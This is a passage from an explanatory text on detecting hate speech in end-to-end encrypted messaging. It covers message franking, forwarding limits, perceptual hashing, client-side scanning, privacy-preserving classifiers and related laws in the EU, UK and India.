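*SoK*, Scheffler and Mayer's (2023) review of moderation under end-to-end encryption, reports that most messaging services now use slight variations of the protocol developed for the app Signal. The protocol keeps changing the keys, so someone who steals today's key can't decrypt last month's messages. A dishonest server could still hand out its own public key in place of the recipient's, so WhatsApp and Signal let users compare a short fingerprint of their keys.

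The mathematics behind encryption could also fail. Schneier (2026) reports in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. But Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) point out in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* that better algorithms already exist.

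### Groups

In a common design for group chats, each member's phone creates a sender key and sends it to every other member in a one-to-one encrypted message. The phone then encrypts each group message once, and the server copies the ciphertext to everybody. When somebody leaves, the remaining members need new keys so that the person can't read later messages.

Replacing keys is slow in a large group. In a group of 1,000, one member has to send a new key to 999 others. Messaging Layer Security, a standard from July 2023, arranges the members in a tree so that the work grows with the logarithm of the group's size, according to youngju.dev's *Secure Messaging in 2026* (2026). The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10.

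Every member of an end-to-end encrypted group has a key to read its messages, but the company that runs the service does not, however large the group is. If the invitation link is on a public website, almost anyone can join and read messages that the company cannot.

### Why a better classifier doesn't help

Scheffler and Mayer define confidentiality under E2EE strictly: neither the service nor anyone watching the network can distinguish the encrypted message from random data. This has a simple consequence for hate speech detection. Let D be any practical classifier that receives only ciphertexts of the same length. Then

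|P(D flags | hateful) − P(D flags | harmless)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. The first probability is the classifier's recall and the second is its false positive rate. The two are practically equal, so a classifier that flags 10% of ciphertexts catches 10% of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. If one message in 1,000 is hateful, so is about one flagged message in 1,000. Picking messages at random would do just as well, and the result is the same for a linear SVM and the strongest language model of 2026.

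The developer also can no longer find out how bad the problem is. On a public platform, annotators can label a random sample of posts to estimate prevalence or notice a new slur, but they can't do either with encrypted messages because they can't read them.

### Which services encrypt

The table shows the position in December 2026 for private messages on some of the largest services.

| Service | End-to-end encryption |
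|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Default since 2016 |
| Signal | Default |
| iMessage, between Apple devices | Default |
| Facebook Messenger | Default for personal chats since late 2023 |
| RCS texts between Android phones and iPhones | Default where available; rollout began in May 2026 |
| Telegram | Optional, in one-to-one "secret chats" only |
| Instagram direct messages | None since 8 May 2026 |
| TikTok direct messages | None |

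*End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today* (Weber, 2026) describes a beta of encrypted Rich Communication Services (RCS), the successor to SMS, for users with recent software and, on iPhones, a supported carrier. Techlore, a privacy website, notes that most Telegram users assume they have more privacy than they do, because the app's end-to-end encrypted chats aren't the default. Telegram can read ordinary chats, groups and channels on its servers, so it could run a classifier on them.

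TikTok encrypts messages only on the way to its servers and while they are stored there. This protects them from thieves, but TikTok holds the keys and can read them. A spokesperson told Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, that TikTok had deliberately not used E2EE and that this made the platform less attractive to people who want to share illegal material. The company says that only trained staff with a demonstrated need can read messages.

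Instagram removed its optional end-to-end encryption, and Meta said this was because very few people had opted in. Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, argues that low use is a poor measure of how many people wanted the option, because it was off by default and available only in some regions. She also lists other possible motives, including a new American law on removing intimate images and Meta's use of conversations with its AI tools for advertising, but doesn't claim to have established the reason.

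The change lets Meta scan messages that it previously couldn't, but it probably helps Meta detect little more hate speech. Few messages became readable if few people used the option, and Meta's classifiers still have to interpret any memes and voice notes in them. Sifaoui makes a similar argument about harm in general, that being able to see a message isn't the same as stopping it. Users could already report messages from encrypted chats, according to dig.watch's *Instagram pulls the plug on encrypted chats*.

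### What the service can still read

Encrypting messages leaves much other information exposed. WhatsApp can read profile photos and the names, descriptions and pictures of groups, and its public channels aren't end-to-end encrypted. A text-based classifier works normally on a group name such as "GROUP out of our town". Signal hides more, including group names.

The service usually also has metadata, data about a message other than its content. The server needs a destination to deliver the message, and it can record the message's arrival time, its size and the internet address it came from. Scheffler and Mayer note that in most widely used services the server can identify both the sender and the recipient, although researchers have designed systems that hide one or both.

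### User reports

The recipient of an encrypted message can read it and show it to anyone. When a user reports someone on WhatsApp, the app sends the company decrypted copies of the last few messages from that person or group. A classifier can then use these messages to rank the reports so that moderators start with the worst, but it makes the same mistakes with coded language and memes as it would on public posts.

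Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) compared ways of detecting unwanted content under E2EE in *Outside Looking In*, a report from the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. They concluded that user reports and metadata analysis were the most likely to preserve users' privacy and security. They also judged both methods effective against abusive messages, spam, misinformation and child sexual abuse material, but called for better measurement of how effective. Hate speech isn't on that list as a separate category. This matters because hate speech, unlike abuse, often has no victim in the conversation who may want to report it.

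Snapchat relies mostly on its users to find hate speech. According to Snap's figures, only 2% of enforcement actions start from automated detection. Losing server-side classifiers might therefore reduce hate speech detection on a service like Snapchat less than one would expect. It would reduce detection more on a platform whose classifiers find most of the hate speech it removes.

A dishonest user can also misuse the report button, most simply by inventing a message, or editing a real one, and attributing it to somebody else. A moderator on an unencrypted service can look up the original, but under E2EE the company has no original, so it needs other proof of what the accused person sent.

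### Message franking

Facebook developed a method called message franking for this purpose and used it in Messenger. The name comes from the stamp that a post office puts on a letter without opening it. *SoK* (Rahalkar and Virgaonkar, 2022), a separate review of the same field, describes the protocol, which relies on a function called HMAC. HMAC uses a secret key and a message to compute a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce without the key.

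1. **Commit.** The sender's phone picks a fresh random key k and computes the code c = HMAC(k, m) for the message m. The code is called a commitment.
2. **Send.** The phone encrypts m and k together and uploads the ciphertext along with c.
3. **Stamp.** The server can't read m, but it computes a stamp on c with a secret key of its own. The stamp also covers who sent the message, to whom and when. The server forwards everything to the recipient.
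4. **Check.** The recipient's phone decrypts m and k, recomputes HMAC(k, m) and rejects the message if the result isn't c.
5. **Report.** If the recipient objects to the message, the phone sends m, k, c and the stamp to the company.
6. **Verify.** The company checks that m and k produce c, and that the stamp on c is its own.

Suppose Ana sends Ben "dinner is at eight" and Ben reports her for writing "GROUP are vermin". He would need a key that turns the invented sentence into the code the server stamped, and finding one is not feasible. If Ana did send a hateful message, she can't disown it, because the stamp shows that the code came from her account. Step 4 prevents her from attaching a false code to make the message impossible to report.

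The random key protects messages that nobody reports. If c were an ordinary fingerprint of the text, the company could compute the fingerprint of "GROUP are vermin" and look for it in everyone's traffic. Because each message uses a fresh key, the same sentence produces a different c every time.

Franking also preserves deniability. A report convinces the company but can't be used as cryptographic proof elsewhere, because only Facebook has the key to check its stamp. If Ben publishes the message and the stamp, outsiders have no more reason to believe him than if he had published a screenshot.

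The protocol had a flaw in how it handled pictures. Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender could prepare one encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and as a harmless one with another. Facebook's reporting system treated the two as duplicates and discarded the abusive one, so the moderator received only the harmless picture. Facebook fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The flaw would have been a serious gap for hate speech, since so much of it is in images.

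A long message may contain one hateful sentence among private details, and a target who has to reveal all of it may decide not to report it. Newer schemes let the recipient reveal only the abusive part and still prove that it is genuine. Another problem is that apps such as Signal can hide the sender's identity from the server, which then has no name to put in the stamp. Nirvan Tyagi and colleagues designed a version in which the sender's phone signs the message in a way that only the recipient and a designated moderator can check. Outsiders can't use the signature to prove who sent the message, because other people could forge one that looks the same to them.

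None of this shows that a message is hateful. Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it did send the slur, and a malicious user can report that message without the ones before it. The company can't look up the rest of the conversation, so it has even less context than usual for the cases that classifiers and people find hardest.

### Tracing a forwarded message

A report identifies the person who sent the message to the reporter, but that person may only have forwarded it. Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart extended franking so that a company can trace a reported message back through the chain of forwards. If A sends something to B, B forwards it to C, and C reports it, the company learns about A as well as B. Until somebody reports the message, its content and path stay hidden.

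Tracing would help a moderator find the author of a widely shared hateful message instead of punishing one of the thousands of people who passed it on. But one report can expose everyone in the chain, including a journalist or a member of the targeted group who forwarded the message as a warning. Kamara and colleagues conclude that tracing, like other techniques besides user reports and metadata analysis, undermines the guarantees of E2EE. The loss of privacy is easier to defend for the original author than for others in the chain.

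### Metadata and forwarding limits

A service can look for suspicious patterns without reading messages, such as a new account that joins 100 groups in an hour or the same few accounts posting in many groups within seconds. Kamara and colleagues note that efforts to detect coordinated fake accounts on social media have relied mostly on metadata. Metadata works for detecting spam because sending in bulk is part of what makes a message spam. Hate speech has no comparable pattern, since a slur sent to one person can have the same metadata as a birthday greeting.

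Even a fairly informative metadata pattern would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 groups exist to spread hate, and a metadata rule flags half of these but only 5% of the others. It would flag 50 hateful groups and 4,995 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%. A service could reasonably use such a rule to decide which group names to check or which reports to read first, but not to close groups. The rule would also flag fast-growing political groups, church groups and football clubs more often than quiet family chats.

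Forwarding limits slow the spread of all forwarded messages, so the platform doesn't have to identify which ones are hateful. In 2019 WhatsApp restricted users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, down from 20. Since April 2020, users have been able to forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already passed through several. The app stores the number of forwards inside the encrypted message, so the server doesn't need to read the message to enforce the limit.

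A rough model shows why the number matters. Let f be the share of readers who forward a message, k the number of chats to which each of them sends it, and g the number of new readers in each chat. Each reader then leads on average to

R = f · k · g

new readers. If 1% of readers forward the message and each chat has 50 readers, R is 10 with a limit of 20 chats, 2.5 with a limit of five and 0.5 with a limit of one. After four rounds of forwarding, one reader has led to 10,000 new readers in that round under the first limit and 39 under the second. Under the third, the message has nearly died out. The model assumes that everyone who forwards uses the full allowance only once. In practice a determined user can forward the message again to another five chats, or copy the text into a new message that has no count.

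Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues tested the five-chat limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using an epidemic model and data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that the limit could delay the spread of a message considerably but would not stop highly viral content. The rough model predicts this whenever R stays above 1. WhatsApp later said that the stricter limit of 2020 had cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. The company didn't say how many of those messages were hateful, and the count would also include harmless ones, such as recipes and flood warnings.

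### What researchers have found in WhatsApp groups

Researchers have studied encrypted groups by joining them. Political activists often post invitation links on websites and social media, and a researcher who joins through a link receives the messages in plaintext, like any other member, without having to break the encryption.

The largest body of evidence on hate comes from India. In *Short Is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), Punyajoy Saha and colleagues studied messages from roughly 5,000 public groups that discussed politics. They looked for fear speech, which presents a group of people as a threat, for example by claiming they are plotting to take over the country. To find enough examples, they searched for words related to Muslims and had annotators label the results. Fear speech reached more chat groups than other messages did, and more users posted it.

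Those messages would have been hard to catch even without encryption. They contained few slurs or insults and often read like news or history, so tools trained to recognise toxic language gave them low scores. Classifiers the team trained to detect such messages also made many mistakes.

This study doesn't show how common hate is on WhatsApp, because the groups were political and open to strangers, and the annotators labelled messages that a keyword search had selected. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, by Simon Chauchard and Kiran Garimella, got closer to ordinary private groups. It examined images from more than 500 closed groups run by workers of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Hateful and false images made up only a small part of the total, and much of the rest was religious or sociable. That is surprising for party groups with a reputation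 for spreading hate, although the images don't show what members typed or said in voice messages.

The best-known Brazilian work deals with falsehood rather than hate. Before the 2018 presidential election, Cristina Tardáguila, Fabrício Benevenuto and Pablo Ortellado collected more than 100,000 political images from 347 public WhatsApp groups. Fact-checkers examined the 50 most widely shared and judged 28 misleading and only four fully true. This shows that false content can reach a large audience through encrypted groups, but not how many of the images attacked people for who they were. The most shared images also may not resemble the rest.

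Tiplines can also collect messages from groups that researchers can't join. A tipline is a phone number, usually run by fact-checkers, to which people forward messages they doubt. Ashkan Kazemi and colleagues compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tipline during India's 2019 general election with those in large public groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well and often received it before it appeared in the public groups. A similar service for hate speech could give a classifier new examples and alert moderators to new slang. But people use fact-checking tiplines to check claims, and those who enjoy an insult would have no such reason to forward it.

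In data donation, volunteers give researchers copies of their own chats, usually through software that removes names and phone numbers. This is probably the best available way to estimate how much hate ordinary users receive, because a survey company can recruit a representative sample and follow up on what people share. However, the other members of a donated group have normally not agreed to take part. Members of openly hateful groups also seem unlikely to volunteer, and if they refuse or leave out their worst groups, estimates of prevalence will tend to be too low.

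### When every member agrees

Reports and tiplines both require somebody who objects. If a group has j members who object to a hateful message, and each of them reports it with probability ρ, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − ρ)ʲ

The examples below are invented and assume that ρ is 10%.

| Group of 200 people | Members who object | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Parents at a school | 20 | 88% |
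| Supporters of a political party | 2 | 19% |
| People who joined to share hatred of GROUP | 0 | 0% |

The number of objectors matters more than the size of the group. Kamara and colleagues call for designs that encourage reports, which in effect means raising ρ. Making the report button easier to find would do this, and it would help in the first two groups but not in the third, which has no objectors. The objectors aren't a random sample either, because an administrator can remove anyone who complains, and people who dislike what they read tend to leave.

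User reports therefore protect people much better from hate sent to them than from hate spread about them. A Muslim woman who receives a threat has a reason to report it, and franking lets her prove it was sent. But when 200 people tell each other that Muslims are dangerous, the targets never receive the messages, so they can't report them or use franking to prove what was said. The harm may come later and offline, when a member acts on what the group has encouraged.

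### Hate meant for a wide audience

As defenders of encryption rightly argue, part of this problem can be addressed without breaking encryption. People who want to spread hate widely need strangers to find them, so they need public channels, invitation links, recognisable group names or accounts on other platforms, all of which ordinary detectors can read. The researchers in India and Brazil found the groups they studied through such links. A platform or a police force can join groups in the same way, although a company that places hidden observers in private groups creates new privacy problems.

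A large audience also makes a report more likely. Suppose a message reaches 100,000 people in 500 groups of 200, and each group independently has a 2% chance of containing someone who will report it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, compared with 2% for a message that stays in one group. If the groups consist mostly of supporters and each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%.

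But the company can't find the other 499 copies from one report. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook could compare every new upload with fingerprints of the known video. Under E2EE, a company can ban the account that sent the reported message and perhaps close that group, but the same text or picture continues to circulate in other groups. The company could find those copies only by checking content on users' devices or computing on encrypted data, which raises separate questions about privacy and law.

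The public material may also be much milder than the private. An organiser can run a channel about crime or national history that breaks no rules, and use it to invite the most receptive followers to an encrypted group. Even an accurate detector would find nothing to remove from the channel. Some groups never look for an audience. Twenty friends who encourage each other to hate their neighbours need no channel or public link, so the company may learn about them only if one of them changes his mind and reports the group.

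## Checking content on the device or under encryption

Client-side scanning checks a message on the user's own phone, before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. In secure computation, the phone and the service run a classifier together without the service receiving the readable message. Either method could detect hate in a group where nobody would report it. But a service that learns the results also learns something about everyone's private conversations. The best-developed systems find copies of known images of child sexual abuse, which is a narrower task than detecting hate speech.

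### Perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image, video or sound that stays similar when someone slightly alters the file. A simple version for pictures has four steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a grey grid nine cells wide and eight cells high.
2. Compare each cell with the one to its right, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits.
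3. Count the positions where these bits differ from those of a fingerprint on the list. This count is the Hamming distance. For example, 10110100 and 10110110 are at a distance of 1.
4. Report a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

Resizing or darkening a picture changes few of the comparisons, so the copy's fingerprint stays close to the original's. A higher threshold allows more bits to differ, which catches more heavily edited copies but causes more false matches. If the list has a million fingerprints and the bits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance, a harmless picture has about a 1 in 27 million chance of matching something on the list at a threshold of 4, and about a 1 in 100 chance at a threshold of 10. Real pictures have more in common than this assumes, so real error rates would be higher.

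*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) notes that Microsoft's PhotoDNA matches images whose fingerprints are close, while Apple's NeuralHash requires the fingerprints to be identical. With either system, a company needs to store only the fingerprints, which matters for child sexual abuse material because possessing the images is a crime in many countries.

### Apple's withdrawn design

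In August 2021, in *Expanded Protections for Children*, Apple announced a system to check photos as iPhones uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. The system would not have checked messages, but it was the first concrete design for client-side scanning from a major company. In its threat model for the system, Apple (2021) described roughly these steps:

1. Apple builds a list of fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments have supplied. It encrypts the list and includes it in the iPhone's operating system.
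2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its NeuralHash.
3. The phone compares this with the encrypted list and records the result in an encrypted "safety voucher", along with a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone can't read the result.
4. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only if the account has reached a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
5. An Apple employee examines the copies. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

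Step 4 relies on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of pieces recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece a point on that line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but one is not, because countless lines pass through it.

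Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photos and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At that rate, an account with five million photos would average five false matches, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

This calculation assumes that errors are accidental and independent. Abelson and colleagues report that outsiders extracted NeuralHash from an earlier version of iPhone software within about two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, people had made harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as chosen targets. An attacker could send someone 30 such pictures. Apple planned to catch these cases with a second, secret fingerprint on its servers and with human review.

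Gizmodo reported in December 2022 that Apple had dropped the plan. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Apple also feared that a tool for finding one kind of content would lead to demands to search for others, including political or religious material in encrypted messages.

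### Why hate speech suits matching badly

Matching works for child abuse images because the same files circulate for years and are illegal almost regardless of context. Most hateful messages are new sentences, so they can't be on a list of known content. An exact fingerprint of a known sentence would miss a copy with one word respelled, while a more tolerant fingerprint could confuse "GROUP are vermin" with "GROUP are not vermin".

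Matching is more useful for hateful pictures and videos that people keep forwarding. After one user reports a meme, software on other phones could find copies in other groups, which the company can't do from its servers. But a fingerprint that ignores small changes may also ignore a caption, so the mean and harmless versions of the skunk meme could have nearly the same fingerprint. Matching also can't distinguish sharing a hateful meme approvingly from forwarding it as a warning.

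Detecting new hate therefore requires a classifier that judges private conversations, and its errors would be far more common than NeuralHash's. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, half the rate at which Davidson and colleagues' model labelled innocuous tweets as hate. A user who sends 10,000 harmless messages a year would have about 100 flagged, so a threshold of 30 would expose almost every active user to review. A threshold of 200 would spare most of them, but it would also miss anyone with fewer than about 100 correctly flagged hateful messages. Errors would also be more common for people who use reclaimed slurs with friends, so they would reach the threshold much sooner than others.

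Languages with little training data add to the problem. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that the EU police agency Europol uses to search text. They expect that searching everyone's phones with such a list would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. If the list contained Albanian slang but its developers had few ordinary Albanian messages to test it on, it might often wrongly flag Albanian speakers. A list of hateful terms would probably have the same weakness.

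### Warnings that stay on the phone

A classifier on the phone can also warn the user without reporting anything. Apple's Communication Safety feature uses one to detect nudity in pictures that a child sends or receives. It blurs the picture and warns the child, who can then choose whether to continue. In the 2021 design, parents could choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings, but Apple received no information. By 2023 the feature covered video and was on by default for children's accounts, and Apple had added a similar warning for users of any age.

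Scheffler and Mayer use "full client privacy" to mean that neither detecting content nor responding to it gives the service or another third party new information. A warning shown only to the user meets this condition, while a notification to parents doesn't.

A messaging app could do the same for hate speech by hiding a probable insult until the recipient taps on it, or by asking the sender to reconsider. The phone has the rest of the conversation, so the classifier could use context that a company lacks even when a user reports a message. A false alarm would require only an extra tap. But a model that fits on a phone has to be fairly small, and anyone can test wordings against it until one passes. More importantly, members of a group who share hate willingly would turn off the filter.

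### Classifying a message without reading it

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties compute a result from their private data without showing each other the data. *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Reich, Todoki and colleagues, 2019) used it to detect hate speech. The sender has a message, the service has a classifier, and the service learns only the label.

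The method splits every number into two random shares. Suppose the secret is 37 and the parties keep only remainders after division by 100. The sender could hold 81 and the service 56, because 81 + 56 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 37. Either share alone reveals nothing about the secret. To add two secrets, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties must exchange messages and use random numbers that a third party has given them in advance.

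1. The sender's program lists the words and word pairs in the message, and the service lists those that its classifier uses. Both convert each entry into a short string of bits with the same function.
2. Each side splits its strings into shares and sends one share of each to the other.
3. They test every entry on one list against every entry on the other. For each bit they compute rᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 2, so rᵢ is 1 if the bits agree. The product of all the rᵢ is 1 only if the whole strings agree.
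4. Adding up these results gives the feature vector x, which has a 1 for each of the classifier's terms that occurs in the message. Neither side can read it, because each has only a share.
5. They compute w·x + b from the shares and check whether it is above zero. The sender passes on its share of the answer, and the service combines the two shares to get the label.

The team tested logistic regression and AdaBoost, which here combined many decision trees that each checked for one term. The data were 10,000 tweets, 60% of them hateful towards women or immigrants. The table gives times for the newer of the team's two programs. Each party ran on its own server with 36 virtual processors.

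| Classifier | Accuracy | Time per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50 words | 72.4% | 0.95 seconds |
| Logistic regression, 50 words and word pairs | 73.8% | 2.6 seconds |
| AdaBoost, 500 words | 73.9% | 9.3 seconds |
| AdaBoost, 500 words and word pairs | 74.4% | 25.8 seconds |

Always answering "hateful" would be right 60% of the time, so these are weak classifiers. The protocol computes the same result as an ordinary program would, so encryption doesn't make them less accurate. The team needed simple models because step 3 accounts for nearly all the running time. A 20-word message has 39 words and word pairs, so 50 features require 1,950 comparisons and 500 features require 19,500. Using all 123,482 features in the dataset took 90 minutes per tweet and was no more accurate. An earlier system based on homomorphic encryption took 19 minutes with fewer than 20 features, and it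 also revealed which of the service's listed words were in the message.

At even one second per message, a service with a billion messages a day would need about 11,000 servers running continuously, and users' phones would have to do the other half of the computation. The classifier also matches whole words, so respelling defeats it as easily as it defeats other word-based models.

The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol and only try to learn extra information. This limitation matters more for hate speech than for most uses, because a person who wants to spread hate could modify the app to submit a harmless message for classification and send a hateful one to the group. Preventing this would require a proof that the classified text and the encrypted message are the same, which would take still more computation.

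### Homomorphic encryption and newer models

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted answer. In a toy version, the phone hides 3 by adding 40 and 5 by adding 21. The server adds 43 and 26 to get 69, and the phone subtracts 61 (40 + 21) to get 8. Real schemes also support multiplication, so a server can compute a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, on encrypted features. The server can't read the result, so it still gets no information about the content from the ciphertext.

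Later work has moved from word lists to transformers. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2024) reports running a BERT model under homomorphic encryption in about 37 seconds using graphics processors. *PUMA* (2023) used multi-party computation to run a seven-billion-parameter language model, which took about five minutes to produce one token. Newer systems may well be faster. BERT is a much better classifier than a weighted sum over 50 words, so these results suggest that the main obstacle is now the computation needed at the scale of a messaging service, rather than the quality of the model.

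Simple lookups are already practical. In 2024 Apple described using homomorphic encryption on iPhones to identify callers and recognise landmarks in photos without revealing the number or the picture to its servers. Only the phone can decrypt the answer, which suits warnings to the user. But a person sending hate has no reason to pass the answer on to a moderator. If the system forces the phone to disclose it, this reveals something about a private message to the service, even if the rest stays encrypted.

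### The security case against scanning

Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, concluded that no form of client-side scanning gives law enforcement substantial benefits without unduly endangering law-abiding people. Their argument has these premises:

1. If software can report a message before encrypting it, the encryption still works but no longer keeps the message between the people in the chat.
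2. The software searches everyone's phone without a warrant or suspicion, which makes it bulk interception. An American wiretap cost an average of $119,000 in 2020, and the researchers regard high cost as a safeguard because it discourages indiscriminate searches.
3. Only policy limits what the software looks for. A government could have a photo of a protest added to the list, or an update could extend the search from images to text. Outsiders would struggle to notice because a list of abuse images has to be secret.
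4. Scanning software gives attackers something new to exploit. China required a filter called Green Dam on new computers from 2009. It searched for political terms as well as pornography, and its bugs let any website that a user visited take control of the computer.
5. Offenders can avoid detection by changing apps or altering files. In one study, nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of images from perceptual hashing.
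6. Attackers can make harmless files that trigger an alarm, either to frame someone or to overwhelm the reviewers.

Evasion and false alarms reduce the benefit of scanning, while the other premises concern harm to innocent people. The researchers therefore doubt that scanning could meet the European legal requirement that intrusions on fundamental rights be necessary and proportionate.

The evasion premise is weaker in practice than the 99.9% figure suggests, because that figure describes what a skilled attacker can do, and many people who forward hateful content won't try to evade detection. Of the copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook found, its fingerprint matching blocked about four fifths at upload, even though some users were deliberately editing the video. The premise about expanding the search is stronger for hate speech than for child abuse images. Countries largely agree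 on what child abuse images are, but a government that can define hate speech could include criticism of itself.

### What defenders of scanning reply

Child-protection groups argue that encryption also harms people. In her letter to Apple, Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative wrote that circulating abuse images violates the privacy of the children in them, and that Apple's own design had shown a way to protect both those children and other users. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles lists of abuse images, wrote in 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and protects privacy, according to anoni.net's Chinese-language summary *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026).

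Defenders of client-side scanning propose safeguards to keep searches from expanding. Apple would have used one list worldwide, accepted only fingerprints from organisations under different governments, and published a code so users could check that their phone had the same list as everyone else's. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations with such protections. Abelson and colleagues object that governments can cooperate; Russia and Belarus, for example, could submit the same list. They add that Apple has given way to China and Russia before. The safeguards would make secret changes harder, but they can't stop a government from openly ordering a company to search for something else.

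Governments also argue that voluntary detection has produced results. The European Commission says that companies' reports help identify victims and investigate offenders. According to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the Commission also says that reports of newly created abuse material have increased more than 200-fold in three years and reports of grooming twelvefold. These figures support detection in general, but they don't show how much scanning encrypted chats would add. Newly created material is also harder to find because it isn't on any list, so detecting it requires classifiers with higher error rates.

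Few of these replies apply to hate speech. No widely accepted organisation compiles a list of illegal hate speech, and countries disagree about what belongs on one. Apple's rule that organisations under two different governments must agree would exclude a lot of content that only one country bans.

### Which laws reach hate speech

| Law | What it covers | Encrypted private messages |
|---|---|---|
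| EU interim regulation | Child sexual abuse only | Excluded |
| EU permanent regulation, under negotiation | Child sexual abuse only | In dispute |
| UK Online Safety Act, power to require scanning | Child sexual abuse; terrorism only in public content | Included |
| India's traceability rule | Several kinds of serious offence, including some against public order | Included |

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging companies from examining private messages, but a temporary exception has let them search voluntarily for child sexual abuse since 2021. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) explains that the exception lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the two institutions could not agree on an extension in time. They restored it in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. CADE Project's *Council of the EU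 approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* notes that the restored version excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, as Parliament had wanted. France called that exclusion "very broad" in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), but consented so that reporting could resume.

Hate speech detection would also go well beyond what the EU has accepted for child abuse in the interim rules. Their recitals state that scanning technology should look only for patterns pointing to concrete suspicion of abuse and should not be able to deduce the substance of a message, which a hate speech classifier has to interpret.

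Negotiations on a permanent law began with a 2022 proposal that would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped mandatory scanning but kept voluntary scanning, according to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*. Euronews (2025) reported that large technology companies broadly welcomed the decision, while Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called it a "Trojan Horse" for mass surveillance.

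By late November 2026, the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (2026). At least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament wants to limit searches to particular suspects and require a judge's approval.

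Then, on 1 December, a leaked document reopened the question of encryption. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter thought this was far from certain.

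None of these EU rules allows a company to scan private messages for hate speech. The Digital Services Act covers illegal hate speech, for example by requiring hosting services to act on reports of illegal content, but it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users send or store.

In the United Kingdom, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages, or to try to develop such technology. The government said in 2023 that Ofcom would use this power only where it was technically feasible, but the power stayed in the law. The power doesn't cover hate speech. Other parts of the Act require services to assess and reduce the risk of certain offences, including stirring up racial or religious hatred. However, Ofcom's codes of practice can't recommend automated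 analysis of privately sent content for that purpose, so a messaging service would rely on measures such as user reports.

India's rule covers more hate speech than the others, although it requires tracing rather than scanning. Under the Information Technology Rules of 2021, a court or an authorised official can order a large messaging service to identify the first person in India who sent a particular message. The permitted grounds include child sexual abuse material, public order and incitement to offences related to public order. The last two can cover hateful messages that threaten to cause violence. Police must already have the message, so the rule doesn't help them detect hate in a closed group.

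India's tracing rule would affect everyone who uses WhatsApp. The company can't know in advance which message an order will concern, so it would have to keep tracing information for every message, including private jokes and messages to journalists. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, and in 2024 its lawyer told the court that the company would leave India if it had to break encryption.

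## How large the loss is on real platforms

The more hate people send in encrypted messages, the more it matters that a company can't scan them. The amount of hate matters in the same way for images, speech and disappearing posts. The weighted average used to calculate a detector's recall across four kinds of hateful image also works across whole channels. This invented example applies one detector to two different mixes of hateful content.

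| Channel | Recall | Share of hate, first mix | Share of hate, second mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| Images | 0.4 | 10% | 30% |
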